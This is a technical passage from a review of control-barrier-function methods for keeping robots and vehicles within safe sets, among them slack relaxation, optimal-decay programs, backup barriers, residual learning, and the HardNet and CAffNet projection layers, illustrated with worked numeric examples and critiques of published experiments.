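where α₀ is a gain function that the designer picks. Wherever b₁ ≥ 0, even the worst allowed input satisfies the CBF condition for h, so no trajectory can cross h = 0 there. The controller then only has to keep b₁ non-negative.

In the one-dimensional example, α₀(h) = 2h gives b₁ = 3 − 3x, so the inner set is x ≤ 1, the largest set that any controller can keep the state in. With α₀(h) = h, the inner set is x ≤ 0.5, which is needlessly small. With α₀(h) = 5h, it is x ≤ 1.5. The actuator cannot keep the state in that set, so the designer has to pick another gain or repeat the construction starting from b₁.

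The difficulty is finding a valid barrier. Once a designer has one, the resulting quadratic program takes about as much computation to solve as an ordinary CBF-QP. According to Agrawal and Panagou, the standard ways to compute the sets that such barriers define, reachability analysis and sum-of-squares programming, scale poorly with the number of state variables. Their own construction scales better but does not always produce a valid barrier.

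### Relaxing the constraint with a slack variable

A slack variable δ keeps the quadratic program solvable without a new barrier. The controller solves

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² + λδ² over u and δ, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) + δ ≥ 0,

and keeps the input limits as hard constraints. The weight λ sets the price of a violation. A large enough δ satisfies the relaxed condition for any input, so the program always has a solution.

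The controller no longer satisfies the constraints strictly, even at states where it could. Suppose the proposed input violates a single row a·u ≤ b by an amount r and the input limits are inactive. Minimising the objective then leaves a slack of r/(1 + λ‖a‖²). For the row 4u₁ ≤ 3 and a command of 1 m/s, r is 1 and ‖a‖² is 16. With λ = 1 the slack is 0.06, and the robot moves at 0.765 m/s instead of 0.75. With λ = 100 the slack is 0.0006. Because the slack is never exactly zero, a positive value does not prove that the hard constraint was infeasible, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes. By the same formula, a larger share of the violation remains when a is small, meaning the input has little influence on h.

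*Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) criticises methods of this kind for lacking safety guarantees. If the slack never exceeds some δ_max and α(h) = ch, there is still a weaker guarantee that h never falls below −δ_max/c on a trajectory that starts in the safe set. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the relaxation deliberately, treating the weight λ as a setting that trades safety for performance. A smaller λ permits more aggressive driving.

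Slack works best as a fallback when the barrier already accounts for the actuators' limits. *V-OCBF* (2025) describes learning such a barrier from recorded data, and the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments.

### Adjusting the decay rate at run time

Zeng and colleagues relax the gain instead. Their optimal-decay CBF-QP chooses a multiplier ω together with the input:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² + p(ω − ω₀)² over u and ω, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −ωα(h(x)) and the input limits.

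Strictly inside the safe set, α(h) is positive, so a large enough ω makes any allowed input satisfy the constraint, and the program is feasible. At the boundary, where h = 0, the term ωα(h) vanishes, so ω cannot let h fall as a slack variable could. It also cannot make the program feasible there if the actuators are too weak to keep h from decreasing.

In the cruise-control simulation, the cars started 100 m behind the leader at speeds from 26 to 32 m/s. The ordinary program became infeasible in the runs that started at 30 and 32 m/s. The optimal-decay version with ω₀ = 1 and a penalty p of 10⁸ completed every run safely. When Zeng and colleagues lowered p to 100 for the 32 m/s start, the car left the safe set after about four seconds. It could have stayed safe, because h started at 42 m and full braking needs only about 24 m. But the multiplier was penalized so lightly that the controller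 could use up the margin before it braked hard enough. Keeping the program feasible at each point can therefore make matters worse if it delays braking.

In *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider the case without input limits. They assume only that the drift alone makes h increase wherever h and L_g h are both zero. They prove that the program is then feasible throughout the safe set, that the controller is Lipschitz continuous under mild conditions, and that the safe set is forward invariant.

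In one of their examples, a fixed gain fails even with unlimited actuators. A robot on a line, with acceleration u as its input, must stay within a metre of the origin. The higher-order construction with both gains equal to 2 gives h = −2xv + 2(1 − x²), where x is the position and v is the velocity. At x = 0 the coefficient of u is zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 4 − 2v². This is infeasible above 1.41 m/s, although the robot is a metre from either limit and can brake without limit. Close to x = 0, the ordinary program produces extremely large commands. A larger fixed gain only raises the speed at which the constraint becomes infeasible, whereas a multiplier ω of 1.125 is enough to restore feasibility at 1.5 m/s.

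### Keeping a backup manoeuvre available

Backup barriers guarantee feasibility under input limits without an explicit formula for the invariant set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the method. The designer supplies a backup policy, such as full braking, and a small base set within which a known controller can keep the state. At each step, the computer simulates the backup policy from the current state over a horizon T. The state belongs to the invariant set if the simulated trajectory stays safe and ends in the base set. The constraints restrict the next input so that a safe backup remains available. The backup policy's own input always satisfies these constraints, so they are always feasible inside the invariant set.

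Suppose the system is dx/dt = x + u, the backup policy is u = −1, and the base set is x ≤ 0. The resulting invariant set is x ≤ 1 − e^(−T), where T is the horizon. Its upper limit is 0.63 for a horizon of one second and 0.95 for three. With the weaker policy u = −0.5, the set never extends beyond 0.5, however long the horizon. A poor backup policy or a short horizon therefore excludes states that the controller could otherwise use. The computer also has to simulate the backup trajectory at every step and add a constraint row for each time it checks along that trajectory.

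In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use reinforcement learning to train the backup policy to reach the base set quickly from as many states as possible. The trained policy doesn't need its own certificate. If it fails from some state, the simulation excludes that state, so poor training shrinks the set but does not make it unsafe, as long as the model of the dynamics is correct. A second policy then learns the task inside the set. Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and better task performance than every baseline on lane-keeping with a unicycle and an aerobatic manoeuvre with a quadrotor with ten state variables.

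### Training BarrierNet to stay feasible

Another approach trains the controller to avoid states where the constraints conflict. The last layer of BarrierNet, a neural network, solves a CBF-QP with learned gains. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks with deadlines, such as reaching one region within a set time while avoiding another. In an earlier version of the method, the quadratic program often became infeasible under tight input limits and training stopped prematurely.

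The new version relies on the same fact as the optimal-decay program. For a barrier of relative degree m, ψ_(m−1) is the last function in the higher-order chain that does not contain the input. Liu and colleagues prove that if ψ_(m−1) is strictly positive for every barrier, large enough multipliers on the last gains make the program feasible, even with input limits. They therefore add ψ_(m−1) to the training objective as a feasibility margin, alongside the task score and the margins to the input limits. They train on simulated trajectories from random starting states.

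The theorem shows that suitable multipliers exist, but the network may not output them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training encourages feasibility without strictly guaranteeing it. The feasibility margin shares this weakness with a penalty for unsafe commands.

### A gain that depends on the state

Zhao and colleagues learn the gain in a similar way but avoid the quadratic program. In their safe-by-design controllers they replace α(h(x)) with

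α(x, h) = a(x)h,

where a(x) is the output of a second neural network, trained together with the controller. CAffNet's projection then enforces the resulting rows. The gain can be small in one part of the state space and large in another, which no function of h alone allows, and the computer does not have to optimise a multiplier at run time.

The safe set stays invariant because the new term still vanishes at h = 0. Along a trajectory that satisfies the row, dh/dt ≥ −a(x)h. The same integrating-factor argument as for a constant gain gives

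h(t) ≥ h(0) exp(−∫₀ᵗ a(x(s)) ds).

If h(0) ≥ 0, the right-hand side cannot become negative as long as a(x) stays finite, whatever its sign. The learned gain therefore affects how quickly the system may approach the boundary, but not whether it can cross. The proof by Zhao and colleagues also covers CAffNet outputs that jump as the state changes. At a jump, their definition of a solution allows any weighted average of the velocities on either side. The inputs on both sides satisfy the linear row, so their average does too.

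This argument assumes that some input satisfies the rows, and an unrestricted a(x) can prevent that. When a(x) is negative, the constraint requires h to rise instead of limiting how fast it may fall. Suppose one multiplier a applies to both arena walls, at p_x = −5 and p_x = 1. The rows are u₁ ≤ a(1 − p_x) and −u₁ ≤ a(p_x + 5), and adding them gives 0 ≤ 6a. If a is negative, no input satisfies both rows anywhere between the walls. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the constraint set is non-empty at every state. A valid CBF does not ensure this, because validity only requires that some suitable gain function exists, and the network may output a different one.

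For a velocity-controlled robot among fixed obstacles, an output function that keeps a(x) non-negative would be a sufficient repair. The robot has no drift, so standing still then satisfies every constraint row inside the safe set. In a system with drift, a(x) would also have to stay above the lower bound that Zeng and colleagues derived, and even that would give only point-wise feasibility.

### The single-integrator experiment

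Zhao and colleagues tested the learned gain on the velocity-controlled robot in the arena described earlier, with three polygonal obstacles. The nominal controller commands a velocity of −2 times the position, which drives the robot towards the origin. The controller network had three hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the gain network had three of 64. The team trained both networks for 10,000 epochs on random safe states, repeated the training with five random seeds, and simulated 10 s runs in steps of 0.01 s. The cost measures how much the controller's commands differ from the nominal ones.

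| Controller | Gain | Mean cost (standard deviation) | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | 0.1 | 1095 | 0 |
| Optimal-decay QP | 0.1, adjustable | 574 | 0 |
| CBF-QP | 10 | 379 | 0 |
| Optimal-decay QP | 10, adjustable | 379 | 0 |
| CAffNet | learned | 226 (95) | 0 |
| HardNet | learned | 5.0 × 10⁵ (1.9 × 10⁵) | 1.13 |
| Plain network with penalty | learned | 1.9 × 10⁷ (2.2 × 10⁷) | 5.59 |

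With the gain fixed at 0.1, only the optimal-decay program reached the goal. The exponential bound predicts this, since at that gain h can lose at most 63% of its initial value in ten seconds. Raising the gain to 10 reduced the cost of the ordinary program by about two thirds, and the adjustable multiplier then gave almost no further improvement. CAffNet with the learned gain had a lower cost still, and a version with fewer candidate projections had the same mean cost. HardNet and the plain network each violated the constraints in about 3% of cases.

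The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the gain. At any one state, the CBF-QP returns the acceptable input closest to the nominal command, so no controller can get closer under the same constraints. CAffNet's lower cost must come from looser constraints or from visiting different states. Zhao and colleagues credit the learned gain, which allows less conservative commands and gets the robot to the goal sooner. They did not report costs for a CBF-QP with the learned gain or with a fixed gain above 10, either of which might have eliminated the difference. Results also vary widely between seeds, and the difference of 153 between CAffNet and the better CBF-QP is about 1.6 standard deviations.

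The units of the cost are unclear too. Zhao and colleagues define it as a mean squared error, but the squared distance between two velocity vectors with components between −1 and 1 is at most 8. The reported figures are probably sums over many time steps.

A large gain also carries little risk in this experiment, because the robot has no inertia and can stop within one time step, so it can safely react late. The car with weak brakes is a harder case for a learned gain, because a gain that is too large can keep the constraints feasible until no input can keep the car in the safe set.

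## Combining a nominal controller with a network correction

The constraint rows fix which inputs are acceptable at a state, but the controller still has to choose among them. In the control experiments with HardNet and CAffNet, a network with weights θ adds a correction f_θ(x) to a nominal input π_nom(x), and the enforcement layer P maps the sum to an acceptable input:

π(x) = P(π_nom(x) + f_θ(x)).

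(P stands for the layer here, not for the matrix of input limits.)

Suppose the velocity-controlled robot is again at (−2, 0), with the unit disc in front of it, the constraint row 4u₁ ≤ 3 and no velocity limits. Its goal is on the far side of the disc, so the nominal input is (2, 0), which drives it straight at the obstacle at 2 m/s. The network adds (0, 0.5). The combined proposal, (2, 0.5), makes the left-hand side of the constraint equal to 8, which exceeds the limit by 5. The nearest acceptable input is (0.75, 0.5), so the layer reduces the forward speed and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

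### Adding first and enforcing last

An engineer can also impose the constraints on the correction, because

A(π_nom + f_θ) ≤ b is the same condition as A f_θ ≤ b − Aπ_nom.

In the example, the second form is 4f₁ ≤ 3 − 8, so f₁ ≤ −1.25. The nearest acceptable correction to (0, 0.5) is (−1.25, 0.5), and adding the nominal input gives (0.75, 0.5) as before. The results match because subtracting π_nom shifts the set of acceptable inputs and the nearest point by the same amount, without changing the set's shape. If the layer kept the original right-hand side and applied 4f₁ ≤ 3 to the correction, it would accept (0, 0.5), and the robot would drive toward the disc at 2 m/s.

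Adding the correction after enforcement fails for a similar reason. Enforcing the row on the nominal input alone gives (0.75, 0), which already reaches the row's limit of 3. Adding (0, 0.5) is still safe because the row does not restrict sideways motion, but adding (0.1, 0) is unsafe because 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 exceeds the limit. In general, the late correction changes the left-hand side by A f_θ, which the architecture does not limit for arbitrary weights. The random noise that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to explore new actions must also be added before the layer, for the same reason.

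A correction added after the condition is enforced can be safe if the designer bounds its length by some ε and enforces a·u ≤ b − ε‖a‖ on the nominal input, which leaves enough slack for any such correction. With ε = 0.5, the row becomes 4u₁ ≤ 1, and the nominal speed drops to 0.25 m/s even when the correction is purely sideways and uses none of the slack. The tightened rows may also conflict where the original ones did not. Enforcing the condition after adding the correction avoids both problems.

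### What the nominal controller contributes

In 2018, two groups independently introduced the method of adding a learned controller's output to that of a hand-designed controller, without an enforcement layer. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A conventional controller can position a gripper, but contact and friction are hard to model. They therefore used a hand-designed controller for positioning and trained a network by reinforcement learning to add the corrections needed to handle contact.

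With the standing blocks aligned, the hand-designed controller and the combined one both succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. With the blocks randomly turned by up to 20°, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 and the combined one in 15 of 20. In about 8,000 samples, or three hours, on the real robot, the network had learned to nudge the blocks into alignment. Reinforcement learning without the hand-designed part needed more samples, performed worse and visited a wider range of states, which Johannink and colleagues note could be dangerous on hardware. The hand-designed part made exploration less erratic but did not limit the combined command.

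*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on six simulated manipulation tasks. In one, the original controller pushed a block to a target at a friction coefficient of 1.0 but pushed it off the table at 0.18. The learned correction fixed this within a million simulation steps, while a network trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block.

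Silver and colleagues also set the last layer of the network to zero at the start, so the correction is zero everywhere and the combined controller initially behaves exactly like the original. With a nearest-point enforcement layer, the same initialisation makes the untrained policy equal to the CBF-QP, so training starts from a working safety filter instead of random commands. Training can still make a good controller worse, because many algorithms improve the policy using a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and is inaccurate at first. Silver and colleagues therefore train the critic alone until its error falls below a threshold, and only then train the correction.

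The other benefit is that the network has less to learn. *Residual MPC* (2025), which adds a learned correction to a walking robot's optimisation-based controller, compares this to the shortcut connections in image-recognition networks. When the desired output is close to something already available, a network learns the difference faster than the whole output. The nominal controller also need not be differentiable, because the derivative of π_nom(x) + f_θ(x) with respect to θ at a fixed state involves only f_θ. This no longer holds if the engineer trains by differentiating through a simulated trajectory, because changing θ then changes the later states, and so the nominal inputs at those states.

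More recent work often replaces the hand-designed part with a network that imitates human demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (2026) reviews several such methods, including one that bounds the correction. Its own method uses human interventions to train the correction network where the base policy fails.

### What the correction adds

Because a CBF-QP uses only the current state, it changes (2, 0) to (0.75, 0) in the disc example. If the nominal controller keeps directing the robot towards a goal directly behind the disc, the robot slows down as it moves along the axis towards (−1, 0) and never gets round the disc. Moving sideways at 0.5 m/s would take the command further from the nominal input at first but let the robot reach its goal eventually. A cost summed over the whole trajectory includes that benefit, so a network trained on such a cost can learn to steer round the disc.

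Min and Azizan train HardNet's correction for the unicycle with two elliptical obstacles on the cost

0.02 Σ [xₖᵀQxₖ + π(xₖ)ᵀRπ(xₖ)],

summed over 50 steps of 0.02 s from each of 1,000 random starting states. The matrix Q penalises mainly distance from the origin, and R penalises the total input, meaning whatever the robot executes. In their tests, the trained controller's cost was a little over half that of the CBF-QP.

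The CAffNet experiment by Zhao and colleagues uses 15 s simulations in steps of 0.1 s and a cost that looks almost the same:

Σ [xₖᵀQxₖ + u_net(xₖ)ᵀRu_net(xₖ)] + x_NᵀQ_Nx_N.

The last term penalises the final distance from the goal. The effort penalty applies only to the correction, u_net, and not to the nominal input. The executed command is written as the nominal input plus u_net, so the penalised quantity includes any change the enforcement layer makes.

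For the robot in front of the disc, with R equal to the identity matrix, the two effort terms rank the same commands differently:

| Executed command | Penalty on total input | Penalty on correction to (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), stop | 0 | 4 |
| (0.75, 0), CBF-QP | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| (0.75, 0.5), steer as well | 0.81 | 1.81 |

Penalising the total input favours low control effort. Training can lower the loss by having the network cancel any nominal input that adds more to the penalty than it takes off the rest of the loss, so the nominal controller is only a starting point. If the network could represent any function and training found the true optimum, the final policy would not depend on the nominal controller. In practice the nominal controller can still matter, for example by determining on which side of an obstacle the first trajectories pass.

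Penalising the correction keeps the policy close to the nominal controller. The best policy then departs from it only where this reduces the rest of the cost, so the optimum depends on which nominal controller is chosen. The penalty makes sense if engineers have tuned the nominal controller and trust it. If the nominal controller wastes energy, the penalty discourages corrections that would reduce the waste.

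Under the second objective, it also matters whether the nominal command stays within the actuator limits. The nominal controller in the CAffNet experiment is a PID controller, which combines the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Suppose an obstacle holds the robot 4 m from its goal while the robot faces the goal. With the published gains, the accumulated error raises the requested speed by 0.2 m/s every second, so the request passes the 1 m/s limit after about five seconds and keeps growing. Zhao and colleagues saturate the nominal command, clipping it to the limits before adding the correction. Without clipping, the network would have to contribute −2 m/s to bring a request for 3 m/s down to the limit, and the cost function would penalise this correction even though the motors impose the same reduction anyway.

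The weights determine how much the choice of effort penalty matters. In CAffNet's cost function, the position term is 1,000 per step when the robot is 1 m from its goal. The effort term, which penalises the difference between the nominal and executed commands, adds at most about 2 when both commands are within the actuator limits. It can exceed the position term only within about 5 cm of the goal, and the robot counts as having arrived once it is within 10 cm. In HardNet's cost function, standing 4 m from the origin adds 1,600 per second and accelerating at 30 m/s² adds 90, so the effort term discourages only violent manoeuvres. Both experiments therefore mostly reward reaching the goal quickly, and differences between their results are weak evidence of which effort penalty is better.

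A correction is worth training when the objective includes something that staying close to the nominal input does not achieve, such as getting around the disc. The objective in the single-integrator experiment by Zhao and colleagues included nothing of that kind.

### Learning from past barrier corrections

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined learned actions with a barrier filter during training. They started from a problem with the obvious design, in which a network outputs an action and a quadratic program adds the smallest correction that makes it safe. The learning algorithm then improves the policy around the network's action, although the robot executed the corrected one. If the network outputs an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers the robot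 around it, the next update should start from the corrected action.

Their remedy is to carry earlier corrections forward. After k rounds of training, the controller is

u_k(x) = u_RL(x) + u_bar(x) + u_CBF(x),

where u_RL is the action from reinforcement learning, u_bar is a second network's estimate of the sum of all earlier barrier corrections at that state, and u_CBF is a new correction. A quadratic program computes u_CBF last, after adding the other two terms. The second network is there to save computation, since exact past corrections would require storing every earlier policy and solving one quadratic program for each.

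In the disc example, suppose the first policy proposes (2, 0) and the filter adds (−1.25, 0). In the next round, u_bar should supply about −1.25 by itself, so that learning continues from the safe command (0.75, 0). If it supplies only −1, the proposal is (1, 0) and the filter adds the remaining −0.25. An error in u_bar therefore changes the proposal but not the guarantee, which depends only on the final program. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance can drop between rounds, but that bound may not hold once a network replaces the exact sum.

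Their safety guarantee is probabilistic because they do not assume an exact model. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty, learns the unknown part of the dynamics from data, and the constraint allows for errors of up to a chosen number of standard deviations. Two standard deviations give 95% confidence at a single state. Covering a whole trajectory is harder because the error must stay within the bounds at every state visited. The quadratic program also contains a heavily penalised slack variable, and the guarantee for the original safe set holds only if the slack is zero.

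In simulation, the method kept a pendulum within 1 radian of upright throughout training, even though the initial model overstated its mass and length by 40%. Under the first policy, the pendulum hovered at the edge of the safe range, where the filter held it. By the last round, the new barrier correction had fallen to zero because the learned terms were already safe. In a second test, the method controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, with a 2 m minimum gap as the hard constraint. It never violated this constraint, while the same learning algorithms without the filter caused collisions in almost every trial. One of the two algorithms never found a good driving policy even with the filter, but it still kept the minimum gap.

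### Blending with a safe controller

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the sum with a weighted average. Their method, AutoSafe, needs a second controller that is known to keep the system safe, and executes

u = (1 − λ)u_learned + λu_safe.

The weight λ rises from 0 deep inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. The formula can be rearranged as u_safe + (1 − λ)(u_learned − u_safe), which is the safe controller's action plus a correction that shrinks to zero at the boundary. Random exploration also shrinks toward the boundary, since the variance of the executed action scales with (1 − λ)².

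The weight depends on a safety margin Δ, scaled to run from 1 to 0, and a sharpness p that a network learns together with the policy:

λ = (e^(p(1−Δ)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

Halfway to the boundary, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 and 0.08 for p = 5, so a larger p delays the intervention. In a cart-pole test, the safe controller held the cart at the centre, while the task required an offset of up to 0.2 m. Larger offsets led to a larger learned p and less reliance on the safe controller. With an abrupt switch to the safe controller instead of a blend, learning stalled at the larger offsets.

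However, averaging the two actions does not guarantee that the result satisfies the constraint rows. Suppose the safe action in the disc example is to stand still and the learned one is (2, 0.5). With λ = 0.38, the robot executes about (1.24, 0.31), which makes the left side of one row about 5, when the row allows at most 3. Satisfying the row would require λ ≥ 0.625, but the formula for λ does not include this condition. AutoSafe relies on a hard switch for protection. When the monitor detects an imminent violation, λ jumps to 1 and the safe controller takes over. In the experiments, that controller can keep the state inside an ellipsoid, and the switch happens at the edge of a smaller ellipsoid. The gap between them must be wide enough that the state cannot cross it in one time step.

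Cao and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives over five random seeds. Each cell gives the mean return (higher is better), followed by the number of safety violations.

| Method | Cart-pole | Blood glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
| CBF filter | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
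| Abrupt switch to safe controller | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Safe controller plus correction | 478 / 16 | −503 / 48 | 0.4 / 1,259 | 1,494 / 523 |
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

AutoSafe had no violations on any task and a far higher return on the quadrotor. On the quadruped, its lead over the abrupt switch is well within the variation between seeds, and on glucose control the switch did slightly better. The fourth row is residual reinforcement learning, with a safe nominal controller and no enforcement after the sum. It still had violations, so a safe nominal controller does not make the sum safe. It also did far worse on glucose control than learning alone, so a nominal controller that suits the task badly can hurt performance.

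The comparison does not include the architecture at the start of this section, because none of the alternatives enforces constraints on the sum of a nominal input and a correction. The CBF filter's violations are not evidence against that architecture either. With a valid barrier, an exact model and feasible constraint rows, there would not be thousands of violations, so probably one of those conditions failed or the time steps caused them.

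AutoSafe solves no optimisation problem while running. In three trials on a real cart-pole, it trained safely with a Raspberry Pi sending commands 50 times a second. However, it needs a certified safe controller in advance, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model behind that controller can limit exploration and performance.

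## Enforcing the rows with a closed-form formula

A solver for quadratic programs finds the nearest acceptable input by successive approximation. A closed-form formula needs only a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so its running time is predictable and it can run on thousands of simulated robots in parallel. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) add in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that a solver is awkward to use on an aircraft, because engineers would have to certify it for every flight scenario and it may not return an answer before the next update is due.

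### One row

For a single row a·u ≤ b, the acceptable input nearest to a proposal u is

P(u) = u − a max(0, a·u − b)/‖a‖².

If the proposal satisfies the row, the maximum is zero and the formula returns u unchanged. Otherwise, the layer has to lower a·u by at least a·u − b. Changing the input by d changes a·u by a·d, which is at most ‖a‖‖d‖ in size, with equality only when d is parallel to a. The shortest sufficient change therefore points along −a and has length (a·u − b)/‖a‖, and this is the change the formula makes.

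For the disc's row, a = (4, 0) and b = 3, and the proposal (2, 0.5) has an excess of 5. The formula subtracts (4, 0) × 5/16 = (1.25, 0), which gives (0.75, 0.5) as before.

Multiplying a and b by the same positive number does not change the result. The formula fails only where a = 0, where the row becomes 0 ≤ b and holds for every input or for none. Min and Azizan note that researchers had already used this formula to learn stable dynamics models and stabilising controllers, each with a single constraint.

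Applying the formula to several rows in turn can fail, because correcting one row may violate another. For example, with the rows u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ u₁ and the proposal (1, 0.5), correcting the first row gives (0, 0.5). Correcting the second then gives (0.25, 0.25), which violates the first row again.

### HardNet's formula for several rows

HardNet-Aff, the version of HardNet for linear constraints, corrects all the rows at once. For constraint rows Au ≤ b, Min and Azizan's formula is

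P(u) = u − A⁺ max(0, Au − b),

where the maximum applies to each row separately and A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A. If the rows also have lower limits, a matching term raises any row that is too low. The formula requires A to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. The matrix AAᵀ is then invertible, and AA⁺ is the identity matrix.

The proof that the output satisfies the constraints takes one line. Multiplying the formula by A gives

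A P(u) = Au − max(0, Au − b) = min(Au, b).

The formula brings each row that the proposal violates exactly to its limit and leaves the values of the other rows unchanged. This is true for any proposal, and so for any network weights.

Min and Azizan also assume that the rows are feasible, but for one-sided rows this follows from full row rank, since some u brings all the independent rows to their limits at once. Rows can conflict, as they do for the two approaching discs, only if some set of weights makes the coefficients of u cancel. Independent rows have no such weights, so HardNet's full-rank assumption rules out these conflicts.

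### Why HardNet's output is not the nearest acceptable input

Suppose a wall runs along the line p_x + p_y = −1 and the robot at (−2, 0) must stay on its side. With α(h) = h, the wall adds the row u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. The network proposes (2, −1.5), which would move the robot forwards at 2 m/s and sideways, away from the wall, at 1.5 m/s. This violates the disc's row, 4u₁ ≤ 3, but satisfies the wall's row, because u₁ + u₂ is 0.5.

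HardNet lowers 4u₁ to 3 and keeps u₁ + u₂ at 0.5, which forces the input to be (0.75, −0.25). The nearest acceptable input is (0.75, −1.5), which leaves the sideways speed unchanged and lets u₁ + u₂ fall to −0.75. HardNet therefore cuts the sideways speed from 1.5 to 0.25 m/s although neither constraint requires it, and that sideways motion would have taken the robot round the disc. HardNet can also reverse the sideways direction. The proposal (2, −0.9) violates both rows, so HardNet moves both to their limits and returns (0.75, 0.25), while the nearest acceptable input is (0.75, −0.9).

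The two methods would agree if the rows were perpendicular, because lowering one row would then leave the other unchanged. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that clipping each row separately solves the quadratic program for every proposal and every set of limits if and only if the rows are perpendicular in the measure of distance that the program minimises. They also show that a designer can always choose a measure that makes independent rows perpendicular. If A is square, one such choice is ‖A(v − u)‖², where v is the output.

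With that choice, their filter and HardNet's formula are the same. HardNet therefore solves a quadratic program that measures distance by how much the row values change. In the example, HardNet's output changes the row values by 5 and 0, for a squared distance of 25, while the nearest point in ordinary distance changes them by 5 and 1.25, for 26.6.

A trained network can compensate for the difference by outputting (0.75, −1.5) directly, which the layer leaves unchanged. At the start of training, however, a correction that starts at zero does not generally reproduce the CBF-QP with HardNet's layer.

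### Too many rows, or nearly parallel ones

Full row rank limits the number of rows to the number of inputs. Because each row may have both a lower and an upper limit, a robot with two inputs can have up to four inequalities, but in only two directions. Speed limits on both inputs use both rows, so an obstacle at an angle to the axes would add a third row and violate the rank condition. In Min and Azizan's unicycle experiment, two obstacles use both rows, leaving none for a third obstacle or for limits on the accelerations, and the experiment includes neither. The single-integrator experiment by Zhao and colleagues has eleven rows for two inputs.

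A redundant row can also cause a failure. With the second unit disc at (3, 0), behind the first, the redundant row 10u₁ ≤ 24 makes AAᵀ non-invertible. A programmer can substitute the general Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which exists for every matrix, but then AA⁺ is not the identity, so the proof fails. For the proposal (2, 0.5), the redundant row cancels most of the correction, leaving a forward speed of 1.83 m/s and making 4u₁ equal to 7.3 instead of 3.

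If the second disc is at (3, 0.1) instead, the rows are barely independent. The new row is 10u₁ + 0.2u₂ ≤ 24.01, and its left side equals 20.1 at the proposal (2, 0.5). HardNet has to preserve that value while lowering u₁ to 0.75, so it raises u₂ to 63. The output satisfies both rows exactly, but the robot would have to move sideways at 63 m/s. The nearest acceptable input is still (0.75, 0.5). The formula cannot also enforce a speed limit, because it allows only two rows and the obstacles use both.

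Mousavi and colleagues handle parallel rows simply, by merging all those that share a direction into one row with the tightest lower and upper limits. In a simulated aircraft, limits on roll rate, sideslip and lateral load gave six constraints on two inputs. The six constraints reduced to two directions, and two clipping operations kept all three quantities within their limits.

The same step would simplify the unicycle experiment with CAffNet. Its rows merge into one interval of speeds and one of turn rates, and clipping each input to its interval gives the nearest acceptable input exactly, with no matrix to invert. Rows that constrain a single output can always be merged. In their function-fitting test, Zhao and colleagues gave HardNet two identical rows, each with its own limits, and its largest violation averaged 0.003 over five runs. The two rows broke HardNet's assumptions, and merging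 them would have restored its guarantee, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when the constraints are set up properly.

Merging rows does not help when they point in more directions than there are inputs. *HardNet++* (2026), a follow-up by a group including Min and Azizan, replaces the single formula with repeated corrections to the output, each using a linear approximation of the constraints. It also handles nonlinear constraints. Under certain regularity conditions, it meets the constraints to any chosen tolerance, whereas HardNet-Aff meets them exactly.

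### CAffNet: projecting onto every small subset of rows

CAffNet has no limit on the number of rows. It relies on the geometry of the acceptable inputs, which form a polyhedron. On each face, edge or corner of a polyhedron, some of the rows are at their limits, and with n inputs, n independent rows are enough to fix a corner. CAffNet therefore tries every small group of rows:

1. If the proposal u satisfies all the rows, return it unchanged.
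2. Otherwise, list every subset of the rows that contains between one row and min(m, n) rows, where m is the number of rows and n is the number of inputs.
3. For each subset γ, with rows A_γ and limits b_γ, compute the candidate P_γ = u − A_γ⁺(A_γu − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w.
4. Discard every candidate that violates any of the m rows.
5. Return the remaining candidate that is closest to u.

The vector w is the output of a second neural network. With w = 0, each candidate is the point nearest to u at which all the rows in the subset are at their limits. For the disc, the wall and the proposal (2, −1.5), there are three subsets:

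| Rows held at their limits | Candidate, with w = 0 | Acceptable | Distance from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | (0.75, −1.5) | yes | 1.25 |
| Wall | (2.25, −1.25) | no, 4u₁ = 9 | 0.35 |
| Disc and wall | (0.75, 0.25) | yes | 2.15 |

CAffNet returns (0.75, −1.5), the nearest acceptable input.

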